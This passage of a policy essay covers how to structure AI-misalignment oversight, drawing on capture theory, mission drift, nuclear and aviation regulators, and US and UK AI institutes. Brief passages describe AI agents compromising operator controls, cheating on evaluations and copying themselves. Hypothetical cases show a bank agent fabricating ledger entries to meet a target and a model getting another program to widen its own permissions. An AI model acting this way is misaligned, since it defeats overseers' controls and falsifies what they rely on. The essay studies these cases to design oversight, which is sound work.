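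Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, even though large chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. A better reply is that the fixed costs of compliance are an argument against regulation in general rather than against having one regulator. Under sector regulators, a start-up that sells to banks, hospitals and schools might have to satisfy three agencies, each with its own forms. One agency with a narrow mandate may be better for keeping small companies' costs low.

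### Dividing what regulators know

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models regulators who will hide what they learn about a company if the company rewards them enough. In the model, dividing tasks and information among several such regulators can reduce the scope for these deals and make society better off.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one office tests a model while another inspects its training records, and the testing office finds a fault. Its silence is worth $60 million to the developer if the records office has found nothing, but only $20 million if the records office also has evidence, because some of the truth will come out anyway. A single regulator doing both jobs would know which situation it was in, and could demand favours worth up to $60 million when it had found nothing in the records. A separate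 testing office would not know, so it could ask for no more than $20 million if it wanted a deal the developer would accept in either case. The government could therefore keep the office honest with a smaller reward for honesty or a smaller penalty for hiding evidence.

The model assumes that regulators make only such safe offers, and the benefit disappears if the two offices secretly bargain together. Separation also conflicts with the need to pool incident reports, which helps regulators notice a fault spread over many sectors. Regulators can avoid much of this conflict by putting each finding in a shared record as soon as they make it, because nobody can sell silence about a finding that is already on file. But separation does little against cultural capture, because officials who sincerely share the industry's outlook can favor it without a secret deal.

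*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) compares a single agency with two separate monitors, one that inspects a company before any accident and another that investigates afterwards. A single agency that does both jobs has a long relationship with the company and more occasions to exchange favours. A separate investigator might uncover both the company's negligence and its earlier deal with the inspector, which makes such a deal riskier. In the model, separation makes capture harder to arrange and increases the likelihood of an investigation after an accident.

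Canada's Department of Transport used to set aviation safety standards, license airlines, run airports and air traffic control, and investigate accidents. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate investigator, the Canadian Aviation Safety Board. AI developers and testers often investigate their own incidents, as UK AISI did after one in its own tests. A separate investigator for AI would be a cheap way to gain some of the benefits of several regulators while leaving one agency in charge of developers.

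Splitting powers can also make corruption worse. In earlier work by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, several officials each demand their own bribe from the same company, and the total becomes excessive. Hiriart and colleagues, who discuss this work, think the result is most convincing where institutions are weak. A milder version could occur anywhere if three agencies each asked a developer for a different concession before letting it release a model.

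### Overlapping and divided powers

Whether several regulators are safer than one depends on how their powers combine. Suppose, for illustration, that any regulator has a 30% chance of being captured. With only one regulator, oversight then has a 30% chance of failing.

Now suppose that three regulators have overlapping powers, so that any of them can stop a dangerous model anywhere. If their chances are independent, all three fail with probability

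0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or 2.7%. If a legislature instead gives each regulator a third of the field, nobody can step in for a captured one. The probability that at least one third goes unguarded is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.657,

or about 66%. The number of regulators is the same, so the whole difference comes from overlap.

Dividing responsibility among three regulators is less risky than the 66% chance of at least one being captured suggests, because one captured regulator leaves only a third of the field unguarded. On average, 30% of the field is unguarded, the same as with a single institution. But a misaligned model that escapes through the unguarded third can cause damage in the other two, so for severe misalignment the chance of any gap matters more than the average.

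Competing private regulators like those Ball proposes have a similar weakness, because each developer needs only one certificate. With three regulators, there is a 66% chance that at least one is captured, and a careless developer would have a reason to choose that one. Ball's threat to withdraw protection from all of that regulator's clients would have to outweigh this attraction.

Independence is a generous assumption, since the same few companies would lobby all three regulators. In the table, each regulator's overall chance of capture is still 30%, but a single campaign sometimes captures all three together. Otherwise, their chances of capture are independent.

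| Chance that one campaign captures all three | Single owner captured | All three overlapping regulators captured | At least one of three divided regulators captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2.7% | 66% |
| 10% | 30% | 11% | 58% |
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 46% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Even a modest chance of joint capture removes much of the benefit of overlap. In the third row, a single owner with better defences, and so a 20% chance of capture instead of 30%, would do about as well as the three overlapping regulators. It would also avoid the main drawback of overlap, which is that each added regulator is another that could wrongly halt a safe model. If each of three regulators had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 27%.

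American sector regulation resembles the divided arrangement more than the overlapping one. If FINRA overlooks a faulty trading agent, the FDA cannot act in its place. However, because sector regulators deal mostly with AI developers' customers, they may be more independent of the developers than three AI agencies would be. A bank that loses money through a faulty agent wants the developer to fix it. The July FRONTIER Act would create some overlap by letting state officials enforce federal rules for developers, although only the commerce secretary could halt a model.

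### Japan's two nuclear safety bodies

Japan had overlapping nuclear regulators before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inspected power stations, and a separate Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to check its safety reviews. In July 2012, an independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament reported that the accident resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the company that ran the plant.

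Its findings include four of the routes to capture described above. The regulators knew less than the companies they supervised. The companies lobbied through their trade federation to weaken or delay new rules. Officials and companies shared a belief that Japanese plants were safe. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and staff moved between the two. Officials once told operators that they need not prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, then asked them to write the justification. A loss of power later disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima.

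An inquiry held after a disaster can mistake ordinary deference for collusion, but it is hard to defend asking companies to explain why a rule is unnecessary as ordinary deference. The Japanese case shows that a second body helps little when it depends on the same experts and shares the same assumptions. To prevent another capture, Japan replaced both bodies in September 2012 with a single, more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, separate from the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

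### Defences against capture

American lawyers have traditionally tried to protect agencies by limiting the president's power to dismiss their leaders. *Insulating Agencies* (Barkow, 2010) argues that this approach neglects other features that help an agency resist a well-organised industry. These include its source of funding, limits on where its staff can work before and after, its relationships with other agencies, the states' power to enforce the same law, and its ability to publish information that wins public support.

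An industry that cannot persuade a regulator can ask Congress to cut the regulator's budget. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight regulated only two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee mortgages that other lenders make. The companies funded the office, but Congress set its spending each year. In 2006 the office reported that Fannie Mae's managers, while under investigation, had used lobbyists to seek a cut in the office's budget until its director was replaced. A regulator of five AI developers could face the same tactic. New York's RAISE Act and the June draft of the Great American AI Act provide for fees from developers, while the July FRONTIER Act does so only to a limited extent. Fees protect an agency best if the law sets them and lets the agency spend them without yearly approval.

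Rules about staff are harder to design for AI because strict ones would keep out the people a regulator needs. General federal ethics law already stops former officials from lobbying the government on specific cases they handled, and it bars senior ones from lobbying their old agency for a year. But an evaluator can still take a technical job at a developer soon after leaving. Ball suggests that the private bodies in his scheme require staff to sell their shares in developers, keep people with recent industry jobs off their boards, and cap the proportion of staff with industry experience. A public agency could adopt all three rules. The cap would be the most useful for preventing staff from sharing the industry's outlook, but it would be difficult to meet while most experts work for developers.

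The three newest bills give other enforcers a larger role by leaving stronger state laws in force. Under these bills, a captured federal office could not stop California or New York from demanding reports, although the states might face the same lobbying.

The July FRONTIER Act would send Congress every halt order but keep evaluators' reports confidential. An agency that could publish a short account of each serious incident could more easily defend its decisions when developers complained. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that American agencies normally have to publish proposed rules, invite comments and give reasons for changes, which makes it harder for one company to steer a revision privately. OpenAI's blueprint does not include that process.

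The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has several of these defences. It gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, and state attorneys general can enforce much of the law it administers. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, expected the bureau to show how well theories of agency design worked in practice. The Supreme Court upheld the bureau's funding arrangement in 2024, but in 2025 the Trump administration's acting director ordered staff to stop most of their work, and Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half. The defences against industry influence gave the bureau little protection from a president who opposed its work, though the states could still bring cases.

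Barkow's defences are easiest to build into a new agency. Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, doubts that Congress will often restructure an agency that an industry has already captured. He proposes a body within the executive branch that would look for capture and document it, and whose recommendations might take effect unless Congress formally objected. For AI, such a body could compare a regulator's decisions with the warnings from its evaluators and ask why the regulator had rejected some of them. Because the body would depend on the president, it would be more useful against developers' influence than against a White House that wanted lenient rules.

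None of this prevents honest officials from sharing a developer's mistaken beliefs. The conclusion of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2013 book from the Tobin Project, lists outside experts and official "devil's advocates" among its suggested defences. An AI regulator could pay a small team to argue, before each major decision, that the model is misaligned and the tests have missed it. The team should include people who have never worked for a frontier developer, and the regulator should have to answer the team's objections in writing.

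## Mission drift and competing duties

Mission drift happens when an institution's effort moves away from the purpose it was created for. A regulator that resisted all industry influence might still drift and spend little time on misalignment, because officials with several duties have good reason to favour the ones whose results other people can see.

### Why agencies neglect what they cannot measure

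Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should reward someone who does several tasks. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers could raise the scores by drilling basic skills, but they would have less time to encourage curiosity or good writing, which the tests do not measure.

In their model, a worker divides effort among tasks, and the employer sees only a noisy signal of the results. If pay depends on the signal, the worker's income varies by chance, and a worker who dislikes risk needs compensation for that. When the measurement errors are independent, rewarding a task at rate α adds a cost of

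½ × r × α² × σ²,

where r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the error. If the variance doubles, so does this cost, so the employer should reward a poorly measured task only weakly. But then a strong reward for anything else will draw effort away from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance altogether.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies this reasoning to American federal agencies. Congress and the president cannot pay an agency by results as a company pays a salesperson, but they can hold unpleasant hearings, change budgets and widen or narrow an agency's jurisdiction. Biber predicts that an agency will do worst on a goal that is hard to measure and competes with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if the officials share Congress's aims. His main case is the US Forest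 Service, which critics have accused of favouring timber over its other duties. Foresters can measure timber by volume, but rare animals are often hard even to find.

An agency's goals do not always compete. A laboratory that tests models' hacking skills can use the same computers to study misalignment, and a hacking test may reveal that a model ignores its instructions. But both kinds of work need the same scarce specialists, so the agency still has to divide their time between the two.

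### An agency with two tasks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency does both cyber testing and misalignment research. Let x be the share of its effort that goes to cyber testing, which leaves 1 − x for misalignment. Each activity yields a benefit equal to the square root of the effort, so the first few researchers add more than the next few. A hacking test produces a score that a politician can announce, while misalignment research may produce years of inconclusive papers. Politicians therefore reward cyber benefits three times as heavily, and the agency chooses x to maximise

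3√x + √(1 − x).

At the best split, the agency cannot gain by moving a little effort from one activity to the other. The marginal rewards are then equal:

3 ÷ (2√x) = 1 ÷ (2√(1 − x)).

Cross-multiplying gives 3√(1 − x) = √x. Squaring both sides gives 9(1 − x) = x, so x = 0.9.

The agency gives cyber testing 90% of its effort and misalignment 10%. The rewards are weighted only 3 to 1, but because returns grow with the square root of effort, the agency divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, or 9 to 1.

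| Reward for cyber benefits relative to misalignment benefits | Effort on cyber testing | Effort on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 to 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 to 1 | 99% | 1% |

If the public valued both benefits equally, an even split would be best, yielding 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41. The agency's choice yields √0.9 + √0.1 ≈ 1.26, only 11% less. But the benefit from misalignment research falls by 55%, from 0.71 to 0.32. Someone who judged the agency by total benefit might hardly notice the neglect.

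An uneven split can be justified. If cyber risks were three times as important as misalignment, 90% would be the right share. The split becomes a problem when rewards depend on how visible the results are rather than how much they matter.

### The American centre since 2023

The US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice and lost the word "safety", but it is not an obvious case of drift, because misalignment was only one of its interests from the start. The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described a vision in March 2024 focused on reducing the risks of models and on watermarks to distinguish synthetic content from real. Its main draft guidance for developers of powerful models was about misuse.

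Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration targeted the institute that month in its mass dismissals of probationary employees. Vice President JD Vance had just said at a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

The first plan was to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. A draft press release left its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In an advocacy group's statement, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed this as a continuation of the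 institute's core mission under a new name.

The centre's stated priorities are better evidence of drift than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the page that describes its current mission, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" the centre should focus on. Misalignment is not among them, and the word "demonstrable" favours the risks that are easiest to measure. The centre also has to serve as industry's main contact in the government and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. These promotional duties compete with testing for a small staff's time.

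Funding does not explain the change in priorities. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, and the centre still had that allocation in November 2026, according to ABC News. An earlier estimate put its operating budget at $15 million, though the two figures may measure different things. The British institute receives about eight times as much.

The centre's leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became the centre's acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had led the institute's safety work, left at about the same time. Such turnover probably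 harms misalignment research more than it harms routine hacking tests, because the research takes longer and depends more on a few people's judgement.

The centre nevertheless gained some responsibilities. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Despite the pause, NIST published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June.

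By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This second renaming is even weaker evidence about its work, because the whole federal government had adopted the term "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

That month, under its new name, the centre also released its most direct work on misalignment. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is a guide for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The definition excludes actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions, so it separates misalignment from misuse fairly well. It also covers actions outside computer security,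 such as unauthorised payments.

The guide contains ten voluntary practices. Developers should give agents only the access they need, limit communication between agents, and expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors. Developers should also rehearse their response to incidents, keep evidence, and strengthen containment before restarting an agent. Other practices cover warning affected parties and notifying the government. The centre has also published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Such cheating is a form of misalignment if the agent passes a test by means its designers did not intend.

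The centre's priorities have therefore drifted away from misalignment more than its work has. The timing of the guide fits the multitask model, because a summer of widely reported incidents had made misalignment easier for politicians to see and increased the reward for working on it. However, the guide is mostly about containing agents that misbehave. It has less on why training produces such agents or how to find faults before they cause incidents.

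### Britain's change from "Safety" to "Security"

Britain was the first to drop "safety" from its AI institute's name. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

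Although this announcement emphasised misuse, the institute's research on misalignment grew. In April the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether models have the skills to copy themselves to other computers without permission. The research agenda it published in May included alignment and control (methods for keeping a model safe even if it is misaligned). In July it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for outside researchers. By March 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, partly through contributions from OpenAI and other partners.

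UK AISI's directors were still warning the prime minister about human control of AI in November 2026, after the institute had moved to the Cabinet Office. The name change did mark a narrower mission, but the institute mostly gave up work on social harms. It had enough money to add work on crime without closing its work on misalignment. The American centre is much less able to do both.

### Nuclear power, aviation and disaster relief

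The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is an older example of an agency that had competing duties for decades. A 1954 law required it to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Congress could easily see how many reactors companies were building, but nobody could count the accidents that strict rules had prevented. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own experts questioned whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as officials assumed.

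Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handled safety, while research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Many of the old commission's regulatory staff moved to the NRC. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work. This finding shows that officials' habits can survive a change in their legal duties, though it does not show that the split was a mistake.

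The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had a duty to promote the industry it regulated. On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. A contractor had packed oxygen generators in the cargo hold without making them safe. Three months earlier, FAA staff had suggested that the agency consider reviewing the fast-growing airline's right to fly. The agency had declined to require smoke detectors in that type of hold, partly because of the cost.

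In October 1996 Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed much, but not all, of the promotional language from its mandate. Biber, writing in 2009, quotes a law that still required the agency's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". American airlines became much safer over the following two decades, but better equipment and data sharing probably contributed more than the new wording. The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, exposed a related weakness: the FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing.

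The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) drifted for a different reason. In March 2003 it ceased to be independent and joined the new Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created in response to the September 11 attacks and whose main concern was terrorism. In fiscal 2005 nearly three-quarters of the department's grant money for emergency services went to programmes focused on terrorism, according to the Government Accountability Office. Officials had rehearsed the response to a major hurricane in New Orleans in 2004, but their plans were still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005.

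FEMA's focus on terrorism only partly explains its poor response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than a thousand people. The agency was slow to deliver food, transport and medical help, and its head, Michael Brown, resigned two weeks after the storm. Congressional investigators also blamed inexperienced leaders and failures by state and local officials, and FEMA was not responsible for the levees that broke.

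In October 2006 Congress kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security but barred the department from taking away its main functions and required its head to have experience in emergency management. These protections lasted for years, but they had a loophole that let the Trump administration put a temporary official without that experience in charge in 2025, instead of nominating someone who met the requirement. An AI agency inside a larger department would face similar pressures, particularly if the department's leaders cared mostly about cyberattacks or exports.

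### Sector regulators face the same pressure

Supporters of a single institution can reply that dividing the work among sector regulators would not prevent neglect, because misalignment would be a minor duty for each of them. The FDA would still answer mainly for unsafe drugs and devices, and FINRA for dishonest or badly run brokerages. In the example above, the regulator would give misalignment only 1% of its effort if the political reward for its main duty were ten times as large as the reward for work on misalignment.

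That could still amount to a lot of people. An AI agency with 100 staff and a 3-to-1 reward would assign 10 of them to misalignment. Eight regulators with 1,000 staff each and a 10-to-1 reward would assign about 10 each, or 80 altogether. But each group would have to learn the same machine learning, and all 80 would study products, leaving nobody to monitor training. A single agency could achieve more with fewer people if it protected their time. The sector regulators' advantage is that one change of leadership could not redirect all of them at once.

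Congress can also make a minor duty harder to ignore. Biber notes that every federal agency has secondary duties, such as reducing paperwork and considering the environmental effects of its decisions. The environmental duty became powerful because outsiders could sue to enforce it. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had not taken the duty seriously when licensing nuclear plants, and the commission had to rewrite its rules. A similar duty to consider misalignment could let outsiders sue a regulator that ignored it. But such lawsuits are slow and expensive, and an agency may respond by writing longer documents instead of making better decisions.

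### Remedies for drift

Lutnick could change the centre's name and priorities with an announcement partly because Congress had never formally authorised it (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). A statute would make such changes harder, but only if it mentioned misalignment. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text of Representative Obernolte's bill on the centre, would instead direct it to reduce misuse, and lists seven security threats, including tampering and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The centre could support standards for reliability and interpretability, and its director could take other actions to measure risks, so research on misalignment would be allowed but not required.

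The theory supports a narrower mandate than that. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should make one person responsible for each task, and should group the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the rest in another. A government could therefore give cyber testing and misalignment research to separate teams with separate heads. The 2026 executive order's focus on cyber risks, which gave much of the testing to the NSA, could even have helped by leaving the centre free to work on harder questions. The teams should still share test facilities and results, because both can learn from the same experiment.

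A larger general budget would be an inefficient remedy. In the worked example, the agency spends 10% of its budget on misalignment at any size, so Congress would have to increase the total fivefold to raise misalignment spending to half of the original budget. Congress could achieve the same result without spending more by reserving half of the original budget for misalignment. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly find that restrictions can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure.

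Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's 2026 allocation, but reserve none of it for misalignment. Reserving 10% would provide $2 million for misalignment, and reserving half would provide $10 million. An agency might relabel other projects to meet such a requirement, so the law should define what counts as misalignment work. The bill would also expire after five years, which would force Congress to review the centre's work but give the centre another reason to favour results that look good in a hearing.

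Required reports work differently because they make neglected work easier to see. If reporting reduced the political advantage of cyber testing from 3:1 to 1.5:1, the share of effort spent on misalignment would rise from 10% to 31%. The House bill requires an annual report on the centre's budget, goals and measures of success, but lets the director decide whether to publish evaluations. Congress would learn more from a separate account of the money, staff and findings on misalignment.

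A badly chosen measure could cause new distortions. If Congress counted how many models the agency tested for misalignment, the agency might run many shallow tests. It would be more useful for the agency to report and explain every serious incident that earlier tests had failed to predict. The agency could not easily hide these failures if victims and developers also reported incidents. This measure would still miss faults that had not yet caused harm, so Congress would also need outside researchers to review the agency's methods.

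Governments have repeatedly dealt with conflicting duties by moving the job of promoting an industry to a separate agency. The Cato Institute's *Structured to Fail*, a review of a book by Christopher Carrigan, describes the Minerals Management Service as another regulator with conflicting duties. It collected revenue from offshore oil and also regulated drilling safety. Revenue is easier to measure than the blowouts a regulator prevents. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010, the government split the service into three bodies.

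This remedy suits the American AI centre because its promotional duties are easy to identify. Opposing foreign regulation requires trade negotiators rather than people who can test a model, so the Commerce Department could give that job to its trade staff. Biber warns that splitting an agency is often impractical when its goals are closely connected, but the centre's goals are not. Deciding who supervises the two offices is harder. If both stayed in Commerce, one secretary would still have to weigh selling American AI against finding fault with it, a conflict much like the one faced by the ministry in charge of Japan's nuclear inspectors before Fukushima. A safety agency outside the department would avoid this conflict, but Congress would have to pay for it and protect it from the priorities of whichever department it joined.

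## Dividing the work between one owner and the sector regulators

A safety agency for frontier developers would know little about hospitals or brokerages, whichever department it joined. A government can therefore make one institution responsible for AI models and the companies that develop them, and sector regulators responsible for how organisations use those models. Most of the difficulty is in cases that involve both, so the law also has to state how one agency passes a case to another.

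### Who handles what

The simplest way to divide cases is by remedy. The owner would take cases where the remedy is to retrain a model, delay its release or contain it better during training, because only the developer can do those things. The sector regulator would take cases where the remedy is to narrow an agent's permissions, add human checks or recall a product. For the model that reports checks it never made, the FDA would decide whether hospitals could keep using the scan software, and the owner would deal with the developer.

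Dividing cases by cause is impractical because nobody knows the cause when an incident begins. A bank examiner can see that an AI agent falsified a record long before anyone can tell whether its training, a careless instruction or an ordinary bug caused it.

Agencies could still give a developer conflicting orders. To prevent this, the law could let each sector regulator set stricter limits in its own field than the owner does, but let only the owner order changes to the model itself. The FDA could then keep a model out of medical scanners even if the owner thought it safe for general use.

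Companies that modify models are harder to assign to either the owner or a sector regulator. If a bank downloaded a model and retrained it on its own records, the banking regulator could supervise that like any other software project. But a company whose retraining made a model much more capable would be acting as a developer, so the law would need a threshold above which the company answered to the owner.

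### Passing cases between agencies

A duty to refer incidents works best if it depends on facts an examiner can observe. For example, a sector regulator could be required to tell the owner within 72 hours when an AI system falsifies a record, gets round a restriction or takes a serious action that nobody requested. The regulator would not have to prove misalignment first. The owner, in turn, would have to warn sector regulators about faults in models used by the firms they regulate.

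American banking law provides for a regulator that ignores a referral. If someone falsely claims that federal deposit insurance covers a product, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can recommend that the responsible banking regulator take action. If that regulator neither acts nor offers an acceptable plan within 30 days, the FDIC can act itself, according to the statute on govinfo. A similar rule would let the institution responsible for AI misalignment restrict a dangerous AI agent inside a bank after the banking regulator had failed to respond. The time limit would have to be hours rather than days if the agent were still doing damage.

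All the agencies would enter incidents in a shared database, recording the model and version, the tools the system could use, what people had asked it to do and what it did. The owner could then notice a fault that caused too few incidents in each sector for any one regulator to see it. In the earlier example with eight regulators, pooling reports made detection much more likely. Congress would have to relax some confidentiality rules, such as the FDA's on trade secrets. Agencies should store details of unrepaired weaknesses separately, in case hackers get into the database.

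Most sector regulators will never employ many machine-learning specialists. The owner could lend them engineers, get them records from the developer, and try to reproduce a fault on its own copy of the model. Each regulator would still make the decisions in its own field. The owner would need to reserve some staff for this work so that more visible tasks did not crowd it out.

The owner would take every case that no sector regulator claims and keep it until another agency accepts it in writing. Sector regulators might then refer awkward cases to the owner just to get rid of them. The law could discourage this by requiring a regulator to keep protecting people in its own field after it refers a case.

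Two agencies may also both claim a case, or argue about it for months. In a chapter of the *Research handbook on public choice and public law*, Jacob Gersen explains that agencies wanting to avoid work may find delay easier than producing poor regulations, and that deadlines can counter this. But unreasonable deadlines can cause bad decisions that courts or legislatures later overturn. A deadline for deciding who handles a case avoids most of that danger, because it does not force anyone to reach a conclusion about the model. For example, the owner could take provisional charge immediately while the agencies had two days to agree. If they failed, a named cabinet member could have ten more days to decide, and the case would stay with the owner if no decision came by then.

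### Two incidents under each arrangement

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to check that the bank's records match those of the payment networks it uses. Managers set the agent a target of resolving 99% of discrepancies by the end of each day. When the agent cannot explain a discrepancy, it invents an entry that makes the records match.

In another case, a developer's engineers use an unreleased model to write software. The developer has barred the model from changing its own access permissions, but the model gets another internal program to change them. The model then finishes its task, and nobody outside the company is harmed.

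| Incident | Arrangement | Who learns first | Who can act | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's agent | Sector regulators alone | The bank's auditors, then the banking regulator | The regulator can make the bank stop the agent and correct its books | The regulator, for the bank; nobody for the model |
| Bank's agent | With a coordinating body | The same, and the coordinator may alert other regulators | The same; the coordinator can ask the developer for help | The same; the coordinator answers for sharing the warning |
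| Bank's agent | Single owner | The bank's auditors, then the owner if the bank recognises an AI fault | The owner can order the developer to fix the model | The owner |
| Bank's agent | Mixed design | The bank's auditors, then the banking regulator, which tells the owner | The regulator deals with the bank and the owner with the developer | The regulator for the use, the owner for the model |
| Unreleased model | Sector regulators alone | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer's managers, to its board |
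| Unreleased model | With a coordinating body | The developer's staff, then the coordinator if the developer volunteers a report | The developer; the coordinator can ask for a pause | The same; the coordinator answers for its own response |
| Unreleased model | Single owner | The developer's staff, then the owner through a compulsory report | The owner can restrict internal use or order new tests | The owner |
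| Unreleased model | Mixed design | The same, and the owner warns sectors that use related models | The owner; sector regulators can check related products | The owner |

The bank and the developer remain legally responsible for their own conduct in every row.

The advantage of the mixed design is clearest in the bank's case. The banking regulator can stop the false entries within a day and knows which accounts to check, while the owner can find out whether the same model falsifies records elsewhere. An owner acting alone might order a good repair to the model but leave in place the bank target that encourages the next agent to cheat.

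A 1962 law already lets American banking regulators examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, which could include running an AI agent. Regulators would have difficulty using that law to examine how a developer trained a model for thousands of other customers.

For the unreleased model, the mixed design is only slightly better than a single owner, because sector regulators have little to contribute. Both designs depend on the developer to notice the evasion and report it honestly. Government evaluators inside the company, or protection for employees who report problems, would make the evasion harder to hide.

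### When duplication helps

The mixed design deliberately gives some work to more than one agency. The political scientist Martin Landau defended this practice in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969), at a time when many reformers wanted every agency to have a separate task. He cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a machine with enough spare components can be far more reliable than the components themselves. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), an Acquisition Talk blog post on military purchasing that quotes Landau at length, illustrates the danger of having no spares. If a process has 100 steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole process works only 36.6% of the time (0.99^100).

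Landau also argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces the passage and gives the example of rocket launches, for which the Defense Department paid more than $400 million on average before SpaceX showed that a launch could cost under $100 million. An AI owner that did all the testing would have a similar problem, because if a model passed, nobody could tell whether the model was safe or the test was bad.

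Landau's case for spares is strongest when components fail independently and each keeps working regardless of the others. But an official might put in less effort when another official has the same job. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose their own policies or levels of effort. In the model, several agencies can be less effective than one because each may leave the work to the others.

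The volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, gives a simpler illustration of the same problem. Suppose that several agencies learn of an incident. Each values an investigation at 10, whoever carries it out, but would bear a cost of 3 to do it. A lone agency always investigates, because 10 is more than 3. If there are n agencies and none knows what the others will do, let q be the probability that each does nothing. In equilibrium, an agency gains equally from investigating and from waiting, so

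10 − 3 = 10 × (1 − q^(n−1)).

This gives q^(n−1) = 0.3. With two agencies, q is 0.3, and the probability that neither investigates is 0.3² = 9%. With three, q is √0.3 ≈ 0.55, and the probability that none investigates rises to about 16%.

The table compares this with Landau's more optimistic case, in which every agency investigates and each has an independent 10% chance of missing the fault.

| Number of agencies | All investigate, but all miss the fault | Nobody investigates, because each may wait for the others |
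|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 25% |

The game also has equilibria in which everyone expects one particular agency to investigate, and it does. Naming a default owner makes this outcome more likely because every agency then knows whose job it is. Other agencies can still investigate, but the basic work no longer depends on agencies guessing what the others will do.

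Ting also finds that duplication can help a legislature when its agencies have different aims from its own. It helps less if even one agency largely shares the legislature's aims, and it can be unnecessary if the legislature can take away an agency's jurisdiction. A backup for the AI owner would therefore be most valuable if the owner were part of a department that also promoted AI exports and Congress found it hard to move the work elsewhere.

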